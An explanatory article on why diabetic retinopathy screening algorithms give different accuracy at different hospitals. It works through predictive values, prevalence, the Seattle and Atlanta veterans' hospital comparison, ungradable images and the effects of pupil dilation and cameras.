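# Why the Same Screening Algorithm Performs Differently at Different Hospitals

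## How an image-screening algorithm works and how its accuracy is measured

An image-screening algorithm is software that estimates from a medical image, such as a photograph of the eye, a mammogram or a chest X-ray, whether a person has a particular disease. Health services use it to find the people who need a specialist among large numbers who mostly feel well. The same version of the program can be accurate at one site (a hospital, clinic or screening programme) and much less accurate at another. Most of the good evidence on why this happens comes from screening for diabetic eye disease.

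### Diabetic retinopathy and its grades

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The American Diabetes Association describes the usual course in *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026). Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls, come first. Bleeding follows, parts of the retina lose their blood supply, and in the last stage abnormal new vessels grow in response. At any point the vessels can also leak fluid into the macula, the central part of the retina that gives sharp vision, causing swelling called macular oedema. About 30% of people with diabetes have some degree of retinopathy, according to a review in *Retinal Physician*.

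Most clinics grade the disease on a five-step international scale. Fourteen people from eleven countries agreed on it in Sydney in 2002, boiling down a research scale of 14 levels into something a general doctor could use, as *Classification of diabetic retinopathy* recounts. Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, gives the signs that separate the grades:

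| Grade | What a grader sees in the retina |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing abnormal |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only |
| Moderate | Also small haemorrhages, fatty deposits (hard exudates) or pale fluffy patches (cotton wool spots), but no sign of severe disease |
| Severe | More than twenty haemorrhages in all four quarters of the retina, or beaded veins in at least two, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one |
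| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina |

In screening, referable disease is disease severe enough, by the local rule, to send the patient to an eye specialist. That typically means moderate retinopathy or worse, or any macular oedema (Sobhi, Sadeghi-Bazargani and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging*). Local rules differ, and England, for example, uses a scale with four grades rather than five.

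People with diabetes need screening because they can have advanced retinopathy without noticing it, and because treatment works. In one large trial of laser treatment for proliferative disease, 15.9% of untreated eyes suffered severe vision loss, compared with 6.4% of treated eyes. The American Diabetes Association therefore recommends a first eye examination at diagnosis for type 2 diabetes and five years after onset for type 1. It recommends repeating the examination every year, or every one to two years for people who have no retinopathy and whose blood sugar is under control.

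England has screened people with diabetes for retinopathy nationwide since 2003. Its programme photographs about 2.2 million people a year, and up to three trained people grade each set of pictures. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England, for the first time in at least five decades. Better control of blood sugar also slows the disease, so the programme may not be the only cause. The grading is labour-intensive because people have to look at millions of photographs, most of which show nothing wrong. The United States has no national programme, and fewer than two-thirds of adults with diabetes there keep up with the recommended eye examinations.

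### One visit, step by step

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, an American screening system, on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. None of them had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The camera operators were practice staff who had never photographed an eye and who received four hours of training.

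The operator takes two photographs of each eye through the pupil, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The software first checks the four pictures for focus, colour, exposure and the area of retina in view. Within seconds the operator learns whether the pictures are usable and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality.

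If the software rejects the pictures, the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all. If all three fail, the participant gets eye drops that widen the pupil, which is called dilation. The operator waits until the pupil is at least 5 mm across or half an hour has passed, and then has three more attempts. In the trial, 64.7% of participants had their pictures accepted on the first try, and 23.6% needed the drops. For 33 of 852 people, about 4%, the software never accepted the pictures. Such images are called ungradable, and how a study counts these people can change its accuracy figures.

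Once the pictures pass, the diagnostic part of the software runs. IDx-DR has separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, most of them neural networks trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images from people with and without the disease. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result for each person. Systems of this kind give each person a score, flag anyone who scores above a threshold and clear everyone else. Abràmoff and colleagues fixed the threshold before the trial began, and an outside contractor held the software so that the company could not adjust it during the trial.

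The patient then gets one of two results. A positive result means referral to an eye care professional, and a negative one means "rescreen in 12 months", according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wording reproduced in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 based on this trial. It was the first system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnostic result without a clinician also reading the image. The product is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since allowed two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, onto the market. The manufacturer of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

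Other countries mostly use the software differently. Scotland has used automated triage since 2011, and Singapore runs a system called SELENA+ nationally. In the triage model that researchers have evaluated in Britain, the software reads the photographs first, then human graders check everything it flags and a sample of what it clears. Most other national programmes have yet to adopt the technology widely. It is also spreading in poorer countries, at least in trials. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports on 2,378 people at 24 Tanzanian hospitals. Among those with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI-supported group reached a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard-screening group.

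A false alarm in an American clinic sends the patient to a specialist, while under triage it takes a little of a grader's time.

### Scoring the software against people

An algorithm's accuracy is measured by comparing its results with a reference standard, the human judgement or examination treated as the correct answer. IDx-DR was tested against a demanding standard. Certified photographers dilated every participant's pupils and took wide, three-dimensional pictures with a second camera, and three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures by majority vote. Participants also had an OCT scan, which measures the thickness of the retina.

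Even a reference standard this careful can miss disease. The OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, but the readers had recognised it in only 6 of them from the photographs. The software found 87.2% of the disease visible in photographs, and 85.9% when disease visible only in the scans was also counted.

A total of 819 people had both a result from the software and a complete reference grading. Of these, 198 had referable disease, meaning more than mild retinopathy or macular oedema, and the software flagged 173 of them. Sensitivity is the share of people with referable disease whom the algorithm flags, here 173/198, or 87.4%. The other 621 did not have referable disease, and the software cleared 556 of them. Specificity is the share of people without referable disease whom the algorithm clears, here 556/621, or 89.5%. The remaining 65 were false positives, so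 the false positive rate was 10.5%, which equals 1 minus specificity.

The main published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. Partway through the study, the researchers recruited extra people with high blood sugar to be sure of finding enough disease. They expected this to distort the result, and the model's adjustment for it changes specificity by more than a percentage point.

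Patients and doctors usually want to know how likely the disease is, given the result. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease. The software flagged 238 people and 173 of them had it, so the PPV was 73%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared people who do not have the disease. The software cleared 581 people and 556 of them did not have it, so the NPV was 96%.

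Unlike these four measures, the AUC (area under the ROC curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC is a convenient summary, but systems with nearly the same AUC can have very different sensitivity and specificity. Sobhi and colleagues describe an early system with an AUC of 0.937 that had a sensitivity of 96.8% for referable disease but a specificity of only 59.4%. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* describes a later system with an AUC of 0.936, a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 91.6%. The two systems were tested on different patients, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is large enough that a clinic would quickly notice it.

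### What changes when the disease is rarer

Prevalence is the share of people screened who have the disease. It was about 24% in the IDx-DR trial, but it differed between recruitment groups. Of the 319 people from the extra recruitment, 101 (32%) had referable disease, compared with 97 (19%) of the other 500. In the English programme, prevalence is 12.2%, under a somewhat different referral rule.

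PPV follows from sensitivity (Se), specificity (Sp) and prevalence (p):

PPV = Se·p / [Se·p + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p)]

The top line is the share of all screened people whom the software flags correctly. The bottom line adds the people it flags by mistake. The formula for NPV has the same build:

NPV = Sp·(1 − p) / [Sp·(1 − p) + (1 − Se)·p]

Suppose two sites each screen 1,000 people with the same software, and sensitivity is 87.2% and specificity 90.7% at both. Only the prevalence differs, matching the trial's at one site and England's at the other.

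| Per 1,000 people screened | Prevalence 24% | Prevalence 12.2% |
|---|---|---|
| With referable disease | 240 | 122 |
| – flagged | 209 | 106 |
| – missed | 31 | 16 |
| Without referable disease | 760 | 878 |
| – cleared | 689 | 796 |
| – flagged by mistake | 71 | 82 |
| All flagged | 280 | 188 |
| PPV | 75% | 57% |
| NPV | 96% | 98% |

Three in four flagged people have the disease at the first site, compared with slightly more than one in two at the second. The PPV is lower at the second site because there are fewer people with the disease to find and more people without it to flag by mistake. The software itself is no worse. It flags people with the disease at the same rate at both sites, and the same is true of people without it.

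The same calculation is simpler in odds. Dividing sensitivity by the false positive rate gives 0.872/0.093, or about 9.4, and a flag multiplies the odds of disease by that number wherever the software runs. Odds of 240 to 760 become roughly 3 to 1, while odds of 122 to 878 become only 1.3 to 1. When prevalence is below about 10%, most of the people this software flags do not have referable disease.

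PPV and NPV therefore change with prevalence unless the test makes no errors. The referral rate, the share of all screened people whom the system refers (the 280 and 188 in the table, plus anyone with ungradable images), also changes. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC need not change, because they treat people with the disease and people without it as separate groups, and the relative size of the groups does not enter the calculation.

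Sensitivity and specificity can still change from one setting to another, however. In an earlier laboratory test, an almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97%, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to a stricter reference standard, to that standard's use of better photographs than novice operators could take for the software, and to a less selected group of patients. The later system with the AUC of 0.936 scored between 0.889 and 0.983 on ten outside sets of images. Differences in prevalence cannot explain that spread, because AUC does not depend on prevalence.

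Two sites that run the same software can still differ in how staff take the pictures (above all, whether they dilate the pupils), which patients they see, how they handle ungradable images, how they define referable disease, and who grades images against that definition. They can also differ in where a fixed threshold falls in the distribution of scores that their own images produce.

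## Seven algorithms tested at two veterans' hospitals, Seattle and Atlanta

In 2021 a group led by Aaron Lee, an ophthalmologist at the University of Washington, published the largest head-to-head comparison of retinopathy screening algorithms up to that time. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues) tested seven algorithms on photographs from two US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, in Seattle and Atlanta. All seven had a higher NPV and a lower PPV in Atlanta than in Seattle.

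### How the comparison worked

The two hospitals supplied 311,604 photographs from 34,901 ordinary screening visits by 23,724 patients between 2006 and 2018. Nearly all the patients were men, nearly all had type 2 diabetes, and none was under active care for an eye disease at the time. Both hospitals used the same model of camera and took at least four pictures of each retina. VA optometrists and ophthalmologists had graded every visit on the five-step scale or marked it ungradable, and these original grades served as the main reference standard.

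The researchers invited 23 companies, and five took part, submitting seven algorithms in total. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* lists the five as Eyenuk and Retina-AI Health (United States), Airdoc (China), Retmarker (Portugal) and OphtAI (France). Each company sent a locked copy of its software on a workstation, which the researchers ran without an internet connection and wiped afterwards. Companies could ask beforehand about the camera, the image format and the number of pictures per visit, and adjust their software to suit.

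In return for taking part, the companies stayed anonymous, and the paper labels their algorithms A to G. In *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) object that health services can tell from the results that some products are much worse than others, but not which ones. They want researchers to limit future tests to companies that agree to be named, and to repeat the tests as new versions come out.

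One company, Eyenuk (2021), identified itself, announcing that algorithm G, the best performer, was its EyeArt system. The version in the study screened for any retinopathy in pictures from a Topcon camera, whereas the version cleared for sale in the United States screened for disease worse than mild in pictures from two Canon models. A separate evaluation, *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019), used version 2.0. The accuracy figures from Seattle and Atlanta describe products as of about 2020. Software versions have changed since then, so the figures shouldn't be applied to products on sale now.

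The researchers kept poor-quality images in the test. Many earlier studies had removed them, which Lee and colleagues give as one reason published accuracy figures look better than theirs. Each algorithm had to give a single answer per visit, refer or don't refer. Visits with any retinopathy counted as referable, because the VA refers even mild cases, and so did visits with ungradable images. A "refer" could therefore mean that the software had detected a microaneurysm or that the images were too poor to grade.

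### Accuracy across both hospitals

Measured against the original VA grades, the seven algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 50.98% to 85.90% and their specificity from 60.42% to 83.69%. The lowest NPV was 82.72% and the highest 93.69%, while the PPV was between 36.46% and 50.80%. All seven were in clinical use somewhere in the world, and the least sensitive would have cleared almost half of the visits that the VA's graders had marked for referral.

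Some of these disagreements could have been the graders' mistakes, so the researchers asked specialists to regrade 735 visits. Part of this sample was consecutive visits. The rest was 50 visits from each retinopathy grade and 50 ungradable visits, half from each hospital, chosen to include enough severe disease to measure. A general ophthalmologist and two retina specialists graded the pictures without seeing the original grades, and a retina specialist settled their disagreements without knowing who had given which grade.

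Against this stricter standard the VA's own graders had a sensitivity of 82.22% and a specificity of 84.36%. Lee's summary in Ophthalmology Times' *AI algorithms* (2020) gives the direction of the difference for each algorithm, and the paper adds some of the figures:

| Algorithm | Sensitivity compared with VA graders | Specificity compared with VA graders |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lower | Higher (90.00%) |
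| B | Lower | Lower |
| C and D | Similar | Lower |
| E and F | Higher (92.71% each) | Lower |
| G (EyeArt) | Similar (80.47%) | Similar (81.28%) |

The percentages imply that the specialists thought 343 visits needed referral. The VA graders had caught 282 of them and algorithm G caught 276, a difference that could easily be chance. With 343 visits, the 95% margin of error on either figure is about four percentage points each way. Lee and colleagues give margins of about 1.4 points, which match one standard error calculated over all 735 visits. A 95% margin should be about two standard errors, calculated over only the 343. Correcting the margins doesn't change the ranking of the algorithms, but small differences between them mean less than the printed margins suggest.

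The algorithms also differed in how serious their misses were. In readable images, the VA graders missed no case of moderate disease or worse. Algorithms E, F and G did about as well, and the researchers estimated savings in grading costs for only these three. Algorithm A missed 25.58% of proliferative cases. That percentage and its statistical test fit 11 misses among 43 visits, a small sample that leaves the exact rate uncertain, but missing 11 such patients is serious.

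Eyenuk objected to the study's grouping of ungradable images with disease. The company recalculated EyeArt's results on the regraded visits after separating out the ungradable ones. On the remaining 542 visits, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 99.4% for mild disease or worse and a specificity of 85.2%. Its sensitivity on the regraded sample is therefore 80% or 99%, depending on how ungradable images are counted. At 99.4%, it could have missed at most two cases of retinopathy. But algorithm G failed to refer 67 of the 343 visits, so in nearly all of those the specialists must have been unable to read the images, while the software accepted them and cleared the patient.

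Eyenuk has a product to sell, but its arithmetic is correct. The recalculation leaves out patients without usable images, but a clinic still has to decide what to do with them. VA policy is to refer them. *Framework for a national teleretinal imaging program to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Conlin, Fisch and colleagues, 2006) reports the recommendations of an expert panel that the VA convened in 2001 to plan its screening programme. The panel wanted every patient with unobtainable or unreadable images sent to an eye-care practitioner, because a small pupil or a cloudy lens can spoil the image and leave disease undetected. By that rule, clearing a patient with an unreadable image is an error even if the patient turns out to be healthy.

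### The hospitals side by side

Staff in Atlanta dilated every patient's pupils as a matter of routine, and staff in Seattle did not.

| | Seattle | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 13,439 | 10,285 |
| Visits | 21,797 | 13,104 |
| Mean age | 62.2 | 63.5 |
| White | 70.56% | 45.48% |
| African American | 12.22% | 49.44% |
| Routine dilation | No | Yes |
| Ungradable visits | 16.23% | 2.47% |
| NPV, lowest to highest algorithm | 77.57–90.66% | 90.71–98.05% |
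| PPV, lowest to highest algorithm | 42.04–62.92% | 24.80–39.07% |

The lowest NPV among the algorithms in Atlanta was slightly higher than the highest in Seattle, while the lowest PPV in Seattle was higher than the highest in Atlanta. On both measures, the hospital made more difference than the choice among the seven competing products.

The University of Washington called the difference between the hospitals surprising and suggested that the algorithms might need a wider variety of training images. In the paper, Lee and colleagues write that the algorithms performed better overall in Atlanta, where fewer images were ungradable, and that dilation is the likely reason. They attribute Atlanta's lower PPV to its lower prevalence of retinopathy, which was 14.79%, compared with 29.95% in Seattle. If that were right, Seattle would have had about twice as much retinopathy as Atlanta among otherwise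 similar veterans.

### Most of the prevalence gap is a gap in image quality

The paper's own breakdown of visits by grade shows where the two prevalence figures come from.

| Original VA grade | Seattle visits | Atlanta visits |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 15,270 | 11,166 |
| Mild | 2,364 | 957 |
| Moderate | 494 | 311 |
| Severe | 110 | 153 |
| Proliferative | 22 | 193 |
| Ungradable | 3,537 | 324 |
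| Total | 21,797 | 13,104 |

The four grades of retinopathy add up to 2,364 + 494 + 110 + 22 = 2,990 visits in Seattle, or 13.7% of the total, and 957 + 311 + 153 + 193 = 1,614 in Atlanta, or 12.3%. The published prevalences can be reproduced only by adding the ungradable visits. In Seattle, this gives 2,990 + 3,537 = 6,527 of 21,797 visits, or 29.9%, which matches the published 29.95% apart from rounding. In Atlanta, it gives 1,614 + 324 = 1,938 of 13,104, or 14.8%.

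The published "prevalence" figures therefore differ by 15.2 percentage points. The difference in the share of ungradable images accounts for 13.8 of those points, and the difference in graded retinopathy accounts for the other 1.4.

The predictive values must also count ungradable visits as positive, along with retinopathy. If only graded retinopathy had counted as disease, clearing every readable visit in Seattle without looking at the images would have given an NPV of 83.6%, higher than the weakest algorithm's 77.57%. With ungradable visits counted as positive, clearing everyone gives an NPV of 70.05%, and all seven algorithms did better than that.

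An ungradable picture can hide disease, so 13.7% is probably too low for Seattle. Among readable visits, 16.4% showed retinopathy in Seattle and 12.6% in Atlanta. Two screening programmes have followed up patients whose pictures were ungradable. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* covers 3,567 people whose images were ungradable at their first screening. At the next one, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% were ungradable again, so about 14% of those with readable second pictures had retinopathy. The rate was higher in an American programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* includes a sample of 799 patients who had a dilated examination within a year of an ungradable result, and about a third of them had a retinopathy code in their records.

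Applying the Scottish rate to the unreadable visits gives a prevalence of about 16% in Seattle and 13% in Atlanta. The American rate gives about 19% and 13%. These are rough estimates because neither the Scottish nor the American patients closely resemble the veterans, but even the American rate leaves a gap of six points between the hospitals, well short of fifteen.

The hospitals did differ in disease severity. Moderate retinopathy or worse was found at 2.9% of Seattle visits and 5.0% of Atlanta visits, so Atlanta would have had more referable disease if only those cases were referred. Proliferative disease was nearly 15 times as common in Atlanta (1.47% of visits against 0.10%). Repeat screening may be part of the reason, because patients found to have advanced disease leave the screening pool for specialist care. Seattle patients averaged 1.6 visits each and Atlanta patients 1.3. Lee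 and colleagues do not test this explanation.

None of this makes the authors' point about prevalence and PPV wrong as arithmetic. The odds calculation from the previous section shows how much of the difference between the hospitals it can explain. In Seattle, the odds that a visit needed referral were 6,527 to 15,270, or 0.43. The lowest PPV there, 42.04%, corresponds to odds of 0.73, so a flag from that algorithm multiplied the odds by 1.7. The same steps for the other figures give:

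| | Seattle | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that a visit needed referral, before the software ran | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| A flag multiplied the odds by | 1.7 to 4.0 | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| A clear result divided the odds by | 1.5 to 4.1 | 1.7 to 8.7 |

A flag raised the odds that a visit was positive by about the same factor at both hospitals. Seattle's PPV was higher because a larger share of its visits counted as positive to begin with, mainly due to its many ungradable pictures. A doctor in Seattle who took a PPV of 63% to mean that 63% of flagged patients had retinopathy would have greatly overestimated how many had the disease, because more than half of the visits that counted as positive there (3,537 of 6,527) were ungradable.

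A clear result from the most reliable algorithm cut the odds almost nine-fold in Atlanta and about four-fold in Seattle, though the best algorithm may not have been the same at both hospitals. Prevalence can't explain this difference, because the calculation already removes its effect. A likely cause is unreadable pictures that the software accepted and cleared. These seem to explain nearly all of EyeArt's misses in the regraded sample, and unreadable pictures accounted for 54% of the positive visits in Seattle and 17% in Atlanta. Small pupils may also have dimmed some pictures that graders could still read, causing the software to miss faint microaneurysms in them. The published totals aren't detailed enough to separate these two causes.

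### What two hospitals cannot separate

The difference in image quality may not be due only to dilation, the obvious explanation. In their methods section, Lee and colleagues call dilation the only difference between the two imaging protocols, but in their discussion they add that Atlanta's protocol also involved extensive training for technicians and retaking poor pictures. Either practice would reduce ungradable images even without eye drops.

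VA policy allowed for such differences. Conlin and colleagues report that the panel left standards for taking and reading the images to each medical centre. The panel saw strong evidence that pictures without dilation were adequate in most cases, but it could not determine whether some patients needed dilating drops or how staff should identify them. A hospital that dilates everyone may well also train its technicians harder and accept fewer bad pictures, in which case dilation is partly a marker for those other practices.

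With only two sites, any difference between them could explain the results equally well. Atlanta had pupil dilation, training, retakes, a different ethnic mix and more advanced disease, as well as better pictures. No statistical adjustment can separate the effects of these factors, because they all occurred together in Atlanta and not in Seattle. In a 2022 article in Retina Today, the team presents imaging protocols, prevalence and patient demographics as hypotheses.

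The recorded differences between the patients are the weakest explanation for the difference in image quality. Lee and colleagues suggest that ethnic background may have affected the photographs, since pigmentation at the back of the eye varies. If so, it probably made Atlanta's photographs harder to grade. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found that people with ungradable images were older and more likely to be non-White than people with gradable ones. The Atlanta patients were slightly older than those in Seattle and far more of them were African American, yet their rate of ungradable images was about a seventh of Seattle's. British volunteers are an imperfect guide to American veterans, and the published comparison of the hospitals does not include cataract, which also blurs the picture.

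Local practice can produce a gap of this size. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* reports that annual rates of readable examinations ranged from 65.7% to 92.7% between clinics in one American network for low-income patients. That 27-point spread is about twice the difference between Seattle and Atlanta. Older patients there were also more likely to have unreadable pictures, so the spread is not purely a matter of staff and equipment.

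The site-by-site results also depend on which visits the original human graders judged ungradable. If Seattle's graders rejected pictures that Atlanta's would have accepted, part of the gap would come from the graders' standards. Regrading a large sample from each hospital under one set of rules would show how much. The specialists regraded some visits from both hospitals, but the main results of that regrading combine the two.

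Eyenuk also objected that old photographs can't follow the software's imaging protocol. Operators in the IDx-DR trial could retake a picture that the software rejected, which is impossible with pictures taken years earlier. Seattle's ungradable rate of 16.23% therefore comes from a clinic working without the software's feedback, and it might have been lower with the software running live. Eyenuk argued that systems the FDA has already cleared need no additional testing, but Lee and colleagues called for prospective trials even after FDA approval. Eyenuk's objection about old photographs supports them, because only a test at a clinic can show how well that clinic follows the imaging protocol.

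Photographing the same people before and after dilating drops isolates the effect of dilation more cleanly, because the patients, camera and operators stay the same. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* did this with 700 people and a hand-held camera. The share of people with at least one ungradable eye fell from 31.0% before dilation to 11.4% after.

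## Pupil dilation, cameras and operators: how the picture itself changes

Eye drops made such a difference to those 700 people because of the way a camera gets light into and out of an eye.

### One opening for light going in and coming out

Light can reach the retina only through the pupil, so a retinal camera sends its flash in and records the returning light through that same opening. Most conventional cameras send the flash in as a ring through the outer part of the pupil and collect the returning light through the middle. Designers separate the two paths because reflections from the front of the eye and its lens can easily obscure the faint image of the retina.

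When the pupil is small, the iris blocks part of the ring, so less light reaches the retina and the picture comes out dark. A 3 mm pupil has little more than half the area of a 4 mm one. Light going to and from the outer parts of the retina crosses the pupil at a slant, and the iris cuts it off first, which leaves a shadow around the edge of the picture. The paths of light entering and leaving the eye are also closer together, so reflections leak into the image as a pale haze. Microaneurysms are tiny dots and are easy to miss in such a picture.

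Manufacturers publish the smallest pupil each camera can work with. Canon's table-top *CR-2 Plus AF* needs at least 4.0 mm. A small-pupil mode lowers this to 3.3 mm but narrows the view from 45 to 35 degrees, which loses about 40% of the area photographed. Kowa gives 4.0 mm for undilated and 5.5 mm for dilated colour photography with its VX-20, and warns that the small-pupil mode makes flare more likely. According to *Photography Auxiliary Functions*, part of another camera's manual, using such a mode on a fully dilated eye overexposes the picture, so an operator who forgets to switch it off can spoil the next patient's photographs.

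Cameras for undilated eyes let the operator aim and focus in infrared light, which the patient can't see, so the pupil stays wide until the flash fires. The flash then shrinks both pupils, even if it strikes only one eye, so the operator has to wait for the second eye's pupil to recover before photographing it. Weaker flashes shorten the wait. Scanlon, Foy and colleagues (2005), in *The Influence of Age, Duration of Diabetes, Cataract, and Pupil Size*, cite flash powers of 10 watts for a digital system and 300 watts for an older one. Dark eyes may need a stronger flash and so a longer wait, as Ghatge and Scanlon (2026) point out in *Mydriasis in Diabetic Eye Screening*. The wait is probably one reason why programmes that avoid drops usually take a single picture of each eye, since every extra view means another flash.

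### Age, cataract and long-standing diabetes

Scanlon's group photographed 3,611 people with diabetes in Gloucestershire, England, first without dilating drops and then with them. Without drops, 19.7% of patients had an ungradable picture, and with drops 3.7% did. Age was the strongest predictor. In undilated photographs, each extra year of age raised the odds of an ungradable eye by 5.8%, so the odds triple over twenty years. Each extra year since the diagnosis of diabetes raised the odds by 2.6%.

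The researchers then looked at why some eyes stayed ungradable after drops. They had photographs of the front of the eye for 161 of these eyes. Of these, 57% had an obvious cataract, a clouding of the lens directly behind the pupil. Another 21% had an early cataract and 9% had no cataract. Most of the rest had other conditions, such as a scarred cornea.

In 54 patients one eye was readable and the other was not, so the readable eye could serve as a comparison. Eight of the unreadable eyes had no cataract, and their pupils were on average a quarter narrower than those of the readable eyes. In the 32 patients with an obvious cataract, the pupils were about the same size in both eyes. Drops can widen a small pupil but can't clear a cloudy lens. The eight people whose only visible problem was a small pupil had had diabetes for 20 years on average, compared with 9 years for the people with obvious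 cataract. Eight is a small group, but the pattern fits what is known about diabetes and the nerves. According to *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, diabetes damages the nerves that supply the muscle that opens the pupil. The usual drops relax the muscle that closes the pupil, so they work less well in people with this damage.

Age also has an effect in routine programmes. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports an ungradable rate of 6.8% for patients under 50 and 31.8% for those aged 70 and over in the US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

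### Who gets the drops

England and Wales dilate everyone's pupils at screening unless there is a medical reason not to. Scotland takes one undilated picture of each eye and gives drops only if the screener judges the picture inadequate. Northern Ireland does the same for people under 50 and routinely gives drops to everyone aged 50 and over. *Population screening for diabetic retinopathy without mydriasis*, a review for the Welsh programme by Hookway, Ayres and Richards (2026), reports that 30% of people screened in Scotland need drops. The share rises from 8.9% at ages 35 to 44 to 62% at 85 and over. According to *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, Thailand's national programme uses no drops and a single view.

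Giving everyone drops takes time, because they need at least 15 minutes to work. A Chinese field team whose results appear below waited 20 to 30. England dilates about 2.6 million people a year, so even at 15 minutes each the waiting adds up to 650,000 hours. The Welsh programme tells patients that they may be unable to drive for up to four hours, and Ghatge and Scanlon say people often cannot resume normal work for six to eight hours. In rare cases the drops cause a sudden, dangerous rise in eye pressure. *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* cites a study in which 9.4% of patients refused screening because of the wait and the discomfort they expected from the drops.

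In many poorer countries, official restrictions mean that staff who screen outside eye clinics do not routinely dilate pupils, according to Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*. Leaving out dilating drops saves time at the screening visit, but patients with unreadable pictures then have to go to an eye department, where they get the drops anyway. This is rarely a problem for young patients. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, an American trial of IDx-DR, used no drops because pilot studies had found them unnecessary at that age, and the examination took 5 to 10 minutes.

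Giving drops only after a failed attempt at a photograph spares most people the drops, but somebody has to recognise the failure while the patient is still in the chair. Scanlon and colleagues raised this as a weakness of the Scottish approach. The IDx-DR trial used software for this check, and 23.6% of participants needed drops.

Dilation policies can differ even within one organisation. Bhaskaranand and colleagues tested EyeArt on visits to 404 American primary care clinics in the same screening network. Staff dilated the patient's pupils at 45.8% of the visits and did not at 53.6%.

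### The same eyes before and after drops

Several teams have photographed the same patients with and without pupil dilation. The table compares the Gloucestershire figures with those for 700 patients in Sri Lanka, from *Examining the Role of Telemedicine in Diabetic Retinopathy*, and with those from two smaller studies that Hookway and colleagues summarise. The Sri Lankan figures are for images rather than people.

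| Place and camera | Ungradable without drops | Ungradable with drops |
|---|---|---|
| Gloucestershire, table-top | 19.7% | 3.7% |
| Sri Lanka, handheld | 43.4% | 12.8% |
| Iran, table-top, first grader | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| Iran, table-top, second grader | 50.3% | 10.0% |
| Brazil, table-top | 14.8% | 8.7% |

Dilating drops helped in every study, but by very different amounts. Part of the variation between studies must come from the graders, because one of the two Iranian graders rejected 12 percentage points more of the same undilated photographs than the other.

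Dilation improves sensitivity much less once unreadable pictures are excluded or counted as referrals. In Gloucestershire, an ophthalmologist examined 1,549 of the patients as a reference. Graders found referable disease in 82.8% of the people who had it using dilated photographs, and in 57.5% using undilated ones. The comparison somewhat favours dilation, because graders had two dilated views of each eye but only one undilated view. When the researchers counted every ungradable patient as a referral, sensitivity was 86.0% without drops and 87.8% with them, but specificity fell to 76.7% without drops and 86.1% with them. A 2018 meta-analysis that Ghatge and Scanlon describe found no difference in sensitivity between undilated and dilated photography after excluding ungradable images.

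Those results are for human graders. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions*, tested a Chinese program, EVisionAI, on 3,392 eyes of people with type 2 diabetes in a rural county. For any retinopathy, sensitivity was 91.4% in dilated eyes and 87.4% in undilated eyes, with overlapping margins of error, and specificity was about 99% in both. The two groups were also different people, since staff dilated everyone whose eyes allowed it, and the researchers had already removed the worst pictures. For early disease, sensitivity was 78% with and without drops, which is weak evidence against the idea that dim but readable pictures made the software miss faint microaneurysms in Seattle. Cloudiness in the eye mattered more than pupil size, and sensitivity fell to 81% in eyes with severe cloudiness.

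### Cameras that need less pupil

Some newer cameras light the retina a strip or a spot at a time and block most of the light that comes back from anywhere else. This reduces the effect of stray reflections, so the camera can work through a smaller pupil. Topcon Healthcare specifies a pupil of 2.5 mm for its NW500, or 2.0 mm in a small-pupil mode that the company confirmed with model eyes. Wales has bought this camera, hoping to stop routine dilation. A review by Hookway and colleagues, meant to help the Welsh programme design its own evaluation of the camera, found no studies of its accuracy.

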